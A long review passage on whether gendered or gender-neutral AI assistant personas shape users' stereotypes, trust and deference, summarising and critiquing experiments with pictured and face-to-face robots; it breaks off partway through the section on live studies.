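# Gendered and gender-neutral personas for AI assistants: what research on robot gender predicts about users' stereotypes, trust and deference

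## What it means for an assistant to have a gender, and why people might stereotype it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary speech or text. Most assistants have a persona, the character conveyed by their name, voice, wording, pronouns and looks, and many personas have a gender. Software has no body or upbringing, so its gender can only come from the features designers choose and the conclusions users draw. Researchers began testing how people react to gendered machines in the 1990s, first with computer voices and then, from about 2005, with robots.

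Suppose a company offers a text assistant in three versions. Emma is called "she", Paul is called "he", and Beacon comes with a notice that it has no gender. The same model writes all the answers, so a user with a leaking boiler gets identical advice from each. The user might still expect Emma to be more patient and Paul to know more about boilers. They might act on Paul's advice sooner, or notice no difference. They might also decide that Beacon is a man, despite the notice.

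### Designers put gender in, users read it out

In *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, a review of experiments on humanoid robots, Perugia and Lisy (2022) divide the gendering of a machine into two steps. Designers "encode" gender when they add cues that lead people to see the machine as female or male, such as a high voice, long hair or a woman's name. The gender they intend is the assigned gender. Users "decode" gender when they attribute one to the machine, and the gender they attribute is the perceived gender. Users often seem to do this even when designers have not encoded a gender.

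A robot's perceived gender can differ from its assigned gender even when the maker has taken a position. SoftBank, the Japanese company behind the humanoid robot Pepper, insists that Pepper is gender neutral, yet Schiebinger (2019) noticed that the company's website called the robot "he". Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, add that people may take Pepper for a boy in Japan and for a woman in the West, and point to its body shape and to marketing that differs by country.

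Robot vacuum cleaners are a clearer case of users supplying the gender themselves, because their designs have few obvious gender cues. The Roomba, for example, is a low disc that beeps. Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 owners for *My Roomba Is Rambo*, and 16 said they talked about their Roomba in gendered terms, always as male. Their reasons included its shape, its colour and a sense that machinery is male territory. In one home, a man had done the vacuuming before the robot came. Two women said "he" because they liked the idea of a man doing the cleaning for them.

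By contrast, Marchetti-Bowick (2009), in *Is Your Roomba Male or Female?*, quotes an owner who decided the Roomba is a girl because it is round and close to the floor and its name ends in "a". If owners can cite shape as evidence for either gender, shape probably doesn't determine which one they choose. More likely, they want to talk about the robot as a character and find their reasons afterwards. That fits Marchetti-Bowick's explanation that people who interact with a robot socially build a mental picture of its personality, which almost always includes a gender.

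It is unclear how much this gendered talk means. Sung and colleagues interviewed enthusiasts recruited on a fan forum, and even among them nearly half reported no gendered talk. Most of those who said "he" also said "it". Calling a vacuum cleaner "he" may take no more thought than calling a ship "she", and it doesn't show that the owner expects the machine to behave in a masculine way.

### The cues thin out from robot to text

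Designers have the most ways to signal gender when the assistant is a robot. Seaborn and colleagues list facial features, body shape, makeup, clothing, movement, voice pitch, names and pronouns. Gendered Innovations' *Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Social Robots*, a Stanford checklist for designers, begins its list of gendering practices with the choice of a male or female name. *Do Robots Have Sex?* (Sparrow, Horn and Eyssel, 2023) includes the machine's intended function, so a nursing robot may suggest a gender before it moves or speaks. An assistant without a body lacks most of these cues, and one without a voice also lacks pitch.

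| Gender cue | Robot | Voice assistant | Text assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, hair, body shape, clothing, colour | Yes | Only in an added picture | Only in an added picture |
| Movement and gesture | Yes | No | No |
| Voice pitch and tone | If it speaks | Yes | No |
| Name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pronouns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of words, manner | If it speaks | Yes | Yes |
| The job it does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
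| The maker's marketing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gender cues in the bottom half of the table are harder to remove than they look. A company can pick a name like Beacon and avoid "she" and "he", but the assistant's job and the way it phrases its answers can still suggest a gender. Japanese, unlike English, has first-person pronouns that carry gender, and Seaborn and colleagues note that this connotation transfers to machines, so an assistant writing in Japanese can suggest a gender through its word for "I".

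The social cues that a chatbot lacks may be the strong ones. Xu et al. (2023) pooled experiments on the social cues of robots and found small effects overall, but medium to large effects of faces and movement on trust and on the sense that someone is present. Those experiments tested humanlike cues in general, so they do not measure the effect of gender directly. Still, an effect found with a robot that has a face will probably be smaller with a chatbot that has only a name.

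### Four things that a stereotype might change

Psychologists divide the traits in gender stereotypes into agentic ones, such as being assertive and capable, which people associate with men, and communal ones, such as being warm and caring, which people associate with women. *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender*, a study of follow-up phone calls to new mothers in China, describes male voices as suggesting competence and female voices as suggesting warmth. People also associate tasks with gender. *How Can I Help You?*, a study of which gender people think appropriate for a conversational agent, gives the example that people find a "male" robot more suitable for repairing technical equipment and a "female" one more suitable for household maintenance.

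Experimenters have looked for such stereotypes in four kinds of outcome, and much confusion comes from treating a result on one as a result on another. The mildest is a trait rating, in which participants score the machine on adjectives such as "warm" or "assertive". The next is a judgment of whether the robot would be good at a job, such as nurse or mechanic. A participant who has seen only a picture has little to go on, and may give the culturally stereotypical answer without believing it or acting on it.

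Trust is the belief that a machine is capable (cognitive trust) or that it means well (affective trust), and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Deference is acting on the machine's advice, request or judgement. Some experimenters observe deference directly by checking whether participants change an answer after the machine gives a different one. Others ask participants what they would do, which is easier but provides weaker evidence. For the user with the boiler, deference is the outcome that has consequences, because they could find Emma warmer, think Paul is the better plumber, trust the two equally and still ring a human plumber.

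These outcomes don't always change together. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt either with a machine or with a human who performed equally well. Participants rated the machines as less competent and less likeable, but trusted them about as much as the humans. The evidence for no difference in trust was strong where researchers measured behaviour, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty, and ambiguous where they used questionnaires. Lower competence ratings therefore don't guarantee less reliance, though the studies compared machines with people, and the pattern may be different when female machines are compared with male ones.

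### Main effects, interaction effects and manipulation checks

The term "main effect" recurs in this literature. Suppose users rate their trust in two assistants, Emma and Paul, from 1 to 7, once after advice about a boiler and once after advice about a crying baby. If Paul scores 5 and Emma 4 on both topics, gender has a main effect, meaning that gender alone causes a difference in trust, whatever the topic.

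Suppose Paul scores 5 and Emma 4 on the boiler, while Emma scores 5 and Paul 4 on the baby. Both average 4.5, so the main effect of gender is zero, even though gender made a difference on each task. This is an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of gender depends on another factor, here the task, though it could equally be the user's own gender. Even with correct arithmetic, researchers who asked only about boilers would conclude that people trust male assistants more, and those who averaged over both topics would conclude that gender is irrelevant.

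A manipulation check tests whether participants perceived the gender that the experimenters intended. If half the participants took the "female" robot for a boy, the experiment did not reliably compare a robot seen as female with one seen as male. Seaborn and colleagues reviewed a decade of research on machines' perceived gender and found that one-third of the studies manipulated gender without measuring how participants perceived it. A null result from such a study is hard to interpret, because gender may have made no difference or participants may not have noticed it.

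### Social rules without thinking

The most influential explanation for why people stereotype machines is "computers are social actors", an idea from Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly" apply social rules and expectations to computers, including gender stereotypes. "Mindlessly" means without deliberation, so a user need not believe that a computer is a woman to stereotype it as one. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had already reported stereotyped responses to computers whose only gender cue was a voice.

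Nass and Byron Reeves gave an evolutionary explanation. Human brains developed in a world where only living things behaved socially, so people respond socially to anything that gives social cues. On this account, a stereotype needs a trigger, and an assistant with no gender cues should escape it. But very small cues are enough, so a name that sounds a little like a woman's could lead users to stereotype an assistant that was otherwise carefully designed to be neutral.

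The account began with an experiment on politeness, not gender. In 1994 Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber had students take a lesson and a quiz on a desktop computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students evaluated the computer on that same machine, others on an identical machine in another room. People tend to evaluate an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer asks for the evaluation than when a third party does, and the students did the same with the computer. Their evaluations averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one, with ten students in each group.

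In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment in the Netherlands with 132 people. She used the original script, in which the computer called itself "this computer" and never "I". Both groups averaged 5.7, whereas the 1994 groups had differed by roughly one and a half standard deviations, a very large gap (a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores). Heyselaar's participants also didn't show a second sign of politeness found in 1994, when students gave more uniform answers on the same machine, which the original researchers read as white lies.

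Reeves and Nass claimed that everyone automatically responds socially to media, and that experience doesn't weaken the response. A direct replication 30 years later found no trace of the effect, which is strong evidence against this part of their account.

It's less clear that the result applies much more widely. Heyselaar suggests that people used to cloud services may have assumed the two computers shared their data, and so been polite in both rooms. The averages fit this explanation fairly well, since the same-machine score hardly changed between 1994 and 2022 while the other-room score rose to about the same level. This is a hint at most, because raw scores are hard to compare across three decades and two countries. Heyselaar also chose the sample size to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed a smaller one. The computer had no voice, face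 or personal name, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an assistant presented as Emma or Paul.

Heyselaar's own explanation is that people treat a technology as social while it is new, and then stop. In support, Heyselaar cites positive results with a talking navigation system in 2005, with Amazon's assistant Alexa and with a lost robot in 2016, and null results with a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021. This sorting looks after-the-fact, because it isn't clear why a chatbot would already have been familiar in 2003 when a robot was still new in 2016. The replication included no new technology for comparison, so it can't separate the novelty explanation from the simpler one that a desktop computer has too few social cues.

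The two explanations make different predictions about chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a study of how people talk with large language models, cites the failed replication but still expects the social-actor account to hold for chatbots, both because they are new and because their social cues are richer than a desktop computer's. If newness is the reason, gender stereotyping of assistants should fade as assistants become ordinary. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes how this could happen, with users gradually developing habits specific to machines and no longer applying the ones they use with people. Stereotyping should last as long as the names and voices do if social cues are the reason. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) takes this second view and asks which configurations of a computer make it a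 social actor again.

Matthew Lombard and Kun Xu proposed a compromise in which the response is not always mindless. As *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) recounts, they suggested that people respond spontaneously to machines with many strong social cues, and project human qualities more consciously onto machines with few. The Roomba owners, who readily explained their behavior, seem to fit the conscious kind, and Beacon's users would too. Withholding an assistant's gender would then make assigning one less of a reflex and more of a choice, and some users might not assign one.

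### Gender as a first category

Another explanation is that people stereotype assistants because of how they perceive each other. People tend to categorise strangers first by gender and age, according to work cited in *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender*, and *The influence of gender stereotypes on gender judgement and impression evaluation* describes this sorting as rapid and automatic for both faces and voices. If people need to assign a gender to form an impression, then an assistant that isn't given one leaves the choice to the user. The user may well choose "male", because there is evidence of a masculine default, a tendency to see machines with few or no gender cues as male.

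Stanford Graduate School of Business has remarked that people ask ChatGPT about its gender, which suggests that these users notice it has no obvious gender and haven't automatically assigned it one. The evidence that people rapidly sort others by gender comes from faces and voices, which typed text lacks. Rapid sorting is therefore probably a better explanation for stereotyping of assistants that talk than of those that communicate only in text.

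### Stereotypes from jobs

Social role theory, which the psychologist Alice Eagly developed in the 1980s, explains gender stereotypes as inferences from the division of labour. People see women doing more of the caring work and men doing more of the work that carries authority, and they infer that women are naturally warm and men naturally assertive. Marchetti-Bowick describes designers reasoning in the same way, from the job to the gender. Pearl, a robot that Carnegie Mellon University built to look after elderly people, had a high voice and red lips, and people called it "she".

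An assistant's job is therefore itself a gender cue, which no designer can remove. Answering, scheduling and reminding are secretarial tasks, which would push users towards seeing the assistant as a woman. The theory also predicts interactions between gender and task more than main effects of gender. Paul should have an advantage on boilers and Emma on babies, and both advantages should weaken as the human workforce changes.

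The Roomba doesn't fit the simple version of social role theory, in which people give a machine the gender associated with its job. Vacuuming is traditionally women's work, but the owners whom Sung and colleagues interviewed still called their Roombas "he". They suggest that people make sense of a new device through the history of similar devices, and that men dominate the history of machinery. Users could associate an AI assistant with either secretaries or computers, and social role theory alone doesn't determine which association they will use.

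### Better information

The rival view is that people rely on stereotypes when they have no better information. A participant who knows only that a robot is female judges it by what women are supposedly like, but has better evidence after learning that it has repaired 400 boilers or watching it repair one. Perugia and Lisy report a similar position from the robotics researcher Tatsuya Nomura, who argues that the context and quality of an interaction may shape people's perceptions more than the robot's gender does.

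If that's right, effects should be largest in experiments where participants see a picture for a few seconds, smaller when they meet the machine, and smaller still after a month of use. Sparrow and colleagues ask for research on people dealing with real robots for much the same reason, since researchers who use written scenarios and videos may be studying people's preconceptions. Withholding gender would then matter mostly in the first minutes, before users find out whether the boiler advice works. This view assumes that users judge the performance fairly. Someone who already doubts that Emma knows about boilers may take one wrong answer from her as proof, but forgive Paul the same mistake.

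## Robots judged from pictures and videos

A cheap way to study a robot's gender is to show people a picture of it, with a detail or two changed for half of them, and ask what they think. Researchers don't have to build a second robot, and hundreds of people can take part from home. Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers on humanoid robots and counted three that used still images and nine that used video. Participants in the image studies looked at the robot carefully and rated it. Most of the videos showed a robot speaking to the camera, though a few showed or described it interacting with someone else. The participants never interacted with the robot themselves, so these studies measure first impressions.

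### Traits and tasks

Much of this work follows the model of an experiment that Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel, psychologists at Bielefeld University in Germany, published in 2012. According to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*, they asked 30 male and 30 female students to evaluate "modern technologies of the future". The students looked at pictures of two robot heads that differed only in their hair and lips. One had longer hair and slightly curved lips, and the other had shorter hair and straight lips.

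The students rated how well each of 24 traits fitted the robot. Twelve were agentic, such as "assertive" and "dominant", and twelve were communal, such as "polite" and "affectionate". The students also rated how likely they would be to use the robot for stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs.

In line with gender stereotypes, the students saw the short-haired robot as more agentic and the long-haired one as more communal, according to the abstract in Mind Hacks' *sexism affects robots* (2012). They thought the short-haired robot was better suited to repairing technical devices and guarding a house, and the long-haired one to household chores and looking after children and elderly people. The "computers are social actors" account predicts this, since hair and lips are small cues and the students had no reason to think either machine was a man or a woman.

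The experiment has two weaknesses, though. Curved lips look a little like a smile, and a smiling robot may seem more polite and affectionate whatever its gender. Pacific Standard's account also suggests that each student judged both heads, and anyone who sees two heads that differ mainly in their hair can guess what the researchers want to know. That guess could explain why the students preferred the short-haired robot for repairs, which a smile doesn't explain.

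Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse (2019), in *The (fe)male robot*, tested a less obvious cue than hair, the shape of a robot's torso. They varied its shoulder width and waist-to-hip ratio. As predicted, participants rated the robot with the female shape as more communal and preferred it for stereotypically female tasks. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants rated the two robots as equally agentic and equally suitable for stereotypically male tasks.

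More recently, Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, found almost the reverse. They preregistered their experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. They used an image generator to make a masculine and a feminine robot, with a reference picture from ABOT, a database of humanlike robots whose perceived age and gender are the subject of *The Shape of Our Bias* (2022). People in a pre-test clearly recognised the gender cues, rating the masculine robot 6.7 and the feminine one 1.4 on a seven-point scale of masculinity.

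In the main experiment, 314 participants each saw one of the robots and rated its suitability for ten tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. For five stereotypically masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or steering a car, the masculine robot averaged 4.78 and the feminine one 4.29, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. For five stereotypically feminine tasks, such as caring for a child or preparing meals, both robots averaged 4.06.

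| Experiment | Gender cue | Stereotypically male tasks | Stereotypically female tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyssel and Hegel | Hair and lips | Male robot preferred | Female robot preferred |
| Bernotat and colleagues | Shape of the torso | No difference | Female robot preferred |
| Grassini and colleagues | Whole body | Male robot preferred | No difference |

When participants preferred one robot for a gendered task, they always preferred the one that matched the stereotype. But it's hard to predict from these experiments which tasks will produce a preference. Grassini and colleagues point to earlier work in which a feminine robot had an advantage on feminine tasks only if it looked very human, and their robot didn't look very human. That might explain their result, but it doesn't obviously explain why changing the hair and lips was enough to produce a preference in the 2012 experiment.

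They also suggest that the two sets of tasks weren't comparable. Repairing a bike is a concrete mechanical job, whereas people have very different ideas of what good therapy or childcare involves, and this could have hidden a small preference. The standard errors allow for a difference of about 0.3 points in either direction, but an advantage as large as the masculine robot had on masculine tasks is unlikely.

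Some participants in this experiment also read a short description of the robot's personality. One version called it independent, decisive and self-confident, and the other warm, gentle and kind. For masculine tasks, the robot with the masculine personality averaged 4.76 and the one with the feminine personality 4.33. The description changed these ratings by nearly as much as a different body did, which is relevant to text assistants because they can convey a personality without a body.

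The effect may also differ between men and women. Men rated the masculine robot 4.67 for masculine tasks and the feminine robot 4.02. Women rated the feminine robot higher than the masculine one for feminine tasks, 4.27 to 3.85, but that gap could be due to chance. Women also rated the feminine robot as less intelligent than the masculine one, while men did not. I would treat the task results as leads to follow up, because the overall test of whether men and women matched robots to tasks differently did not reach statistical significance.

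### Trust

Someone can think that a robot looks right for a job without trusting it. When Bernotat and colleagues asked about trust separately, participants reported more cognitive and affective trust in the robot with the female shape. The higher affective trust fits the stereotype of women as warm, but the higher cognitive trust is harder to explain, because men are stereotyped as the competent ones and these participants had rated the two robots as equally agentic. Perhaps they liked the female shape better and rated it higher on everything favourable, although that wouldn't explain the equal ratings for agentic traits.

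The result for cognitive trust is also less secure than the one for affective trust. In an earlier report from 2017, the same three researchers used the same kind of body shapes and found more affective trust in the female robot but no effect of male gender on cognitive trust.

Grassini and colleagues found no difference in trust between the robots. They asked participants whether they would trust the robot, like to interact with it and accept its help, and averaged the three answers. The study had enough participants for a roughly 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, so it would probably have detected a moderate effect. The participants who thought the masculine robot better suited to masculine tasks did not, on the whole, trust it more, which is a good reason not to treat a rating of suitability as a sign of trust.

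A robot's task may matter more than its gender. Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021), in *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads*, showed 89 people a picture of the robot Pepper with either a blue tie and the name Alexander or a pink scarf and the name Alexandra. A short text described the robot's work in a hospital, where it either analysed medical data to give an overview of treatment plans or used data on patients' behaviour to give them emotional support. The researchers expected people to trust a robot more when the task suited its gender.

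Participants had more trust in the capacity of the analytical robot, regardless of its gender. On a seven-point scale, the analytical robots averaged 5.0 and the social ones 4.6. Alexander scored slightly higher than Alexandra, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It was also about the same for both tasks (0.19 points for the analytical task and 0.24 for the social one), with no sign of an interaction between gender and task. Social role theory would have predicted an advantage for Alexandra on emotional support.

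With 89 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of gender. Alexander scored slightly higher than Alexandra on competence and capacity trust, as the stereotype predicts, but he also scored slightly higher on warmth and moral trust, where the stereotype predicts the opposite. All of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

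A bigger problem is that Alexander didn't look very male. In a pre-test with 12 people, Alexander scored 5.56 and Alexandra 7.67 on a scale from 1 (mostly male) to 9 (mostly female), so both were on the female side of the midpoint. The experiment therefore compared a robot that people saw as clearly female with one they saw as nearly ambiguous, which makes it a weak test of male against female. The social task had a similar fault, since people in the pre-test thought it was about as analytical as social.

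Neuteboom and de Graaf also report a trend towards seeing gendered robots as emotionless objects when their tasks contradict the stereotype. I wouldn't put much weight on it, because they ran 18 tests, three on each of six outcomes, and about one should come this close to significance by chance alone. The only two clearly significant results were effects of the task.

Bryant and colleagues (2020), in *Why Should We Gender?*, tested trust in robots across a range of occupations and included a robot whose gender was withheld. Georgia Tech's *People Think Robots Are Pretty Incompetent and Not Funny, New Study Says* describes the method, which the team used in this study and a companion one, with 200 participants across the two. Participants watched videos in which a humanoid robot gave its name as James in a male-sounding voice, gave its name as Mary in a female voice, or just said "Hi" in a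 neutral voice. They then judged how competent the robot would be in various jobs.

The robot's gender made no significant difference to people's trust in its competence. Ayanna Howard, who led the research, said the team was surprised, because they had designed the studies to look for gender bias. They saw only very slight differences in a couple of jobs, such as a preference for a male robot as a package deliverer. How competent people thought the robot was at its job predicted their trust better than the robot's gender or their own, although this is close to true by definition when the question is whether they trust the robot to do that job.

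Howard wondered whether a stronger prejudice against robots had hidden a weaker one about gender. Participants thought robots would make poor surgeons, security guards, nurses, nannies and comedians, and if people think no robot could do a job, a robot's gender hardly matters. But they also thought robots would make good receptionists and package deliverers. Many people associate receptionist work with women, so a female robot could have been rated higher for that job. It apparently was not, so low expectations of robots can be only part of the explanation.

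### When the robot has no stated gender

Most participants in the Georgia Tech studies assigned a gender to the neutral robot, even though it gave no name and its voice was meant to sound neither male nor female. The most common answer was male, followed by neutral and then female. This is evidence of a masculine default, but a limited one, since some people chose "neutral" when they had the option.

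If many people saw the neutral robot as male, then comparing it with James partly means comparing two male robots, and equal trust in them is unsurprising. But participants didn't trust Mary, the female robot, significantly less either. On this evidence, leaving a robot's gender unspecified has little effect on trust, but designers can't count on users to see the robot as genderless.

In *What's in a name?*, Ladwig and Ferstl showed 40 people pictures of humanoid robots in a mock marketing survey and asked them to name each robot. Participants overwhelmingly chose male names, and older participants did so even more. The survey didn't mention gender, so participants had less reason to give the answer they thought they should give.

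However, most personal names are gendered, so someone asked to name a robot usually has to choose a gender too. The task shows which gender people pick when they must, but it probably overstates how often they would think of a robot as male without being asked. A questionnaire that offers only "male" and "female" has the same problem. A "neutral" option is also hard to interpret, because a participant may tick it to mean that the robot has no gender, that they can't tell, or that they don't care.

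Grassini and colleagues found that people rated both robots as more suitable for masculine tasks than for feminine ones, on average 4.53 to 4.04. The gap disappeared only for the robot that had both a feminine body and a feminine personality. The researchers suggest that people think of robots as masculine by default, so it takes several feminine cues to change that impression. It's also possible that people think machines are better at mechanical work, and that several of the masculine tasks were mechanical.

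The effects of a robot's perceived gender can be confused with those of its perceived age. In *Models of (Often) Ambivalent Robot Stereotypes*, 120 people rated 80 robots. They saw female robots with cues such as eyelashes or clothing as more communal, consistent with earlier findings by Eyssel and Hegel and by Bernotat and colleagues. They also saw robots with childlike features, such as cartoonish eyes, as more communal, but as less agentic and less suited to tasks. A designer who gives a robot large eyes and a small, soft body to avoid gender may therefore replace one stereotype with another. Similarly, if an experimenter's "female" robot also looks younger, participants may be reacting to its apparent age.

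### Taking a robot's advice

Few of these studies measure anything close to deference. The closest is *The advisor robot* (Powers and Kiesler, 2006), in which a humanoid robot gave people health advice online. Powers and Kiesler varied the robot's voice and the dimensions of its head, and measured how willing people were to follow the advice. They used mediation analysis to test whether the data fit a chain in which the voice affects people's impression of the robot, and that impression affects their willingness to take its advice.

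The male voice made people more likely to see the robot as knowledgeable, and people who saw it as knowledgeable were more willing to follow its advice. The user with the leaking boiler would then follow Paul's advice because the voice makes Paul seem to know about boilers, not because of the voice itself.

The evidence is stronger for the first link in this chain than for the second. The experimenters controlled which voice people heard, so we can attribute differences in impressions between the groups to the voice. They couldn't control how knowledgeable each person found the robot. Someone who generally likes robots might both think this one knowledgeable and be willing to follow its advice, without the first causing the second. People also often fail to follow health advice they meant to follow.

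The result points in the opposite direction from Bernotat and colleagues' finding that people had more cognitive trust in a female body shape. The two findings may be compatible, since this study varied a voice giving health advice and Bernotat and colleagues varied the shape of a silent torso. The voice result is more relevant to an assistant that speaks but has no body. But it is from 2006, when very few people had taken advice from a talking machine. If people treat technology socially because it is new, the effect may have faded since.

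### How far a first impression goes

The main advantage of pictures is control, but researchers have to trade it against the strength of the gender cue. In Neuteboom and de Graaf's experiment, a tie and a scarf changed almost nothing else about the robot, but they also barely changed its apparent gender. Grassini and colleagues made robots whose intended gender was unmistakable, but they acknowledge that the masculine robot had broad shoulders and the feminine one pink accents, and that posture and facial expression differed too. A person might choose the broad-shouldered robot to guard a house because it looks stronger, which would be a reaction to a masculine body but not necessarily a belief about men.

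People may also adjust their answers. Bernotat and colleagues found that participants' impressions depended partly on their desire to give socially acceptable answers, their sexist attitudes and their beliefs about how men and women should behave. Someone who suspects that a study is about sexism may rate the two robots equally to avoid looking prejudiced, while someone else may go along with the stereotype because the picture seems to suggest it. Because these pressures work in opposite directions, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the one reported.

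Some of these studies support the view that people stereotype because they lack better information. In *Do Robots Need to Be Stereotyped?*, Dufour and Ehrwein Nihan (2016) tested part of this idea with 121 people and found that a robot's technical characteristics influenced people's judgements more than its gender did. Neuteboom and de Graaf similarly found that a description of the robot's work affected trust, while its gender did not. In both studies, a little relevant information seems to have mattered more than gender, even though participants hadn't seen the robot work.

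Studies that use pictures are better evidence of how people choose an assistant than of how they respond to its answers. Someone choosing between assistants by name and portrait in an app is in much the same position as a participant in one of these experiments, and may well choose Paul for the boiler and Emma for the baby. But once users have asked about the boiler, they can also judge the assistant by its answer, which none of these participants could do.

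## Robots met face to face

In a live experiment, participants can hear the robot talk, catch its mistakes and decide whether to do what it asks, and researchers can record what they do. But a team with one robot can test only one person at a time. Most of the experiments below had fewer than 150 participants, and several had fewer than 50.

### Giving money, explaining and asking for help

In *Persuasive Robotics*, Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009) had a humanoid robot at Boston's Museum of Science ask 134 visitors for a donation. Each visitor received five dollars beforehand and was free to keep it. Before asking, the robot described its hardware and software and argued that the uneven distribution of technology is one of the world's most important problems. Its recorded voice was a woman's for some visitors and a man's for others.

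83% of visitors donated when the robot had a female voice, and 56% when it had a male voice. Men donated significantly more often to the female robot, while women showed little preference. In the questionnaire, people tended to favour the robot of the opposite sex. Men rated the female robot's trustworthiness at 83% and the male robot's at 75%, according to CSTWiki's summary of the paper, from Eindhoven University of Technology. Women rated them at 77% and 82% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

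Donating on request is a form of deference, and a gap of 27 percentage points is large. But visitors' preference for a robot of the opposite sex looks more like attraction or politeness than the effect of a gender stereotype. If visitors had thought a female robot more honest or caring because they believed women are, women should have favoured it too.

Details in Siegel's thesis, also called *Persuasive Robotics* (2009), make the result less certain. People filling in the questionnaire could overhear the robot, so the team used one voice for a large batch of visitors before switching to the other, sometimes on a different day. As a result, the visitors who heard the male voice and those who heard the female voice came from partly different crowds. The scripts also differed slightly in the line about keeping leftover money. Only one actor voiced each gender, so visitors may simply have liked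 one recording better.

These flaws could explain why the female robot did better overall, but they less easily explain why men and women responded differently. The evidence for that difference is weak for donations. Siegel's direct test gave a p-value of about 0.11, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. The same test was significant for credibility and engagement.

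The thesis also describes about 60 more visitors whose hand the robot tried to shake. Among them, 72% of those who met the female robot gave money, as did 67% of those who met the male one, so the gap nearly disappeared. These visitors gave larger amounts to the robot of their own sex, whereas the earlier visitors had given more to the robot of the opposite sex. Only about a dozen of them met the male robot, which is too few to show that a handshake reverses the preference, but the result does suggest that the original preference may not be very stable.

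Two smaller studies, summarised by Perugia and Lisy, repeated the donation appeal with other robots. Makenova and colleagues (2018) gave the small humanoid robot NAO a male or female name and voice, and the 36 participants donated more to the female version. You and Lin (2019) divided 64 people among a blue male robot, a pink female one and a grey neutral one. Men found the female robot more credible, but the review lists no overall effect of gender on donations. None of the three teams checked what gender people perceived the robots to have.

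Powers, Kramer and colleagues (2005), in *Eliciting information from people with a gendered humanoid robot*, studied how much people explain to a robot. People explain less to someone they think already knows the subject, and the researchers expected users to assume that a female robot knew more about dating. They had 33 people discuss first dates with a robot that had either grey lips and a male voice or pink lips and a female voice. Users used more words to explain dating norms to the male robot, especially when women discussed the norms for women.

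A related report on dating conversations, *Common Ground in Dialogue with a Gendered Humanoid Robot* (2005), complicates this explanation. Women explained more to the male robot, but men generally explained more to the female one. If everyone had assumed that the female robot was the expert, men should also have explained more to the male robot. Perhaps people talk more to a robot of the opposite sex, just as the museum visitors trusted such a robot more. The experiment had 33 participants, too few to settle which explanation is right.

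Either way, this kind of effect could matter for an assistant. A user who assumes that Paul knows about boilers might describe a leak to him in less detail than to Emma, and so get worse advice from him, even though both personas use the same model.

*Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of deference to a robot's advice. In the study, 72 people played a game in which they chose ingredients for an alien's drink. For each of ten choices, they could decide themselves or spend an extra credit to let a robot adviser decide. They didn't learn which choices were right until the end, so they couldn't judge the adviser by its record. The robot's projected face and synthetic voice were either both male or both female.

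Players handed over an average of 5.0 of the ten choices to the female adviser and 4.6 to the male one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether the adviser had the same gender as the player also made no difference. In the questionnaire, players rated the two advisers about equally on trust.

The adviser's expression mattered more than its gender. Players handed over an average of 5.3 choices when the adviser's eyebrows and lips turned up, and 4.3 when they turned down. They also rated the friendlier face almost a point higher for trust on a seven-point scale. But players who said they trusted the adviser were hardly more likely to ask for its help, and the correlation of 0.15 was low enough to be due to chance. This is another reason not to treat a trust questionnaire as a measure of deference.

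The abstract of this paper also reports that people felt more "reactance", meaning resistance to pressure, when the robot was of the opposite gender, but the results don't really support this. Overall reactance and anger were about the same in both cases. The only difference was the number of negative thoughts players wrote down, which averaged 0.7 with an adviser of the opposite gender and 0.3 with one of the same gender.

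### Matching the robot to the job

Tay, Jung and Park (2014) compared a typically male task with a typically female one, which none of the experiments above did. Their 164 participants met a robot that did either security work, such as dealing with an intruder, or healthcare work, such as taking the participant's temperature. The robot had either the name John and a male synthetic voice or the name Joan and a female one.

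*Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) reports that people were more accepting of the robot when its gender fitted the stereotype for its job, but that the fit had no effect on how much they trusted it. As a guard, the robot seemed more useful and acceptable when it was called John than when it was called Joan, though only the name and voice differed. Tay told Motherboard that the team had expected men to have more rigid stereotypes than women, but found no strong difference. The robot's personality, outgoing or reserved, affected how suitable it seemed for a job more than its gender did.

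This is some of the best evidence that a stereotype can persist after people meet a robot, because the participants still preferred John after seeing Joan do the job. As in the picture experiment by Grassini and colleagues, though, the stereotype affected how suitable a robot seemed for the work but not how much people trusted it.

*Keep an Eye on the Task!* (Kuchenbrandt, Häring and colleagues, 2014) used two tasks that required exactly the same actions. The 73 participants sat at a touchscreen table and sorted 15 items into either a sewing box or a tool box, while a NAO robot called Nera or Nero told them where to put each item. Some of the instructions were deliberately poor, including three to put an item in a compartment that was too small.

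The robot's gender had no significant effect on how competent people thought it was or on how often they ignored its instructions. Whether the robot's gender matched the task didn't matter either. The one exception was that men worked faster with Nero (5.0 seconds per item) than with Nera (5.9 seconds), while women worked about equally fast with both.

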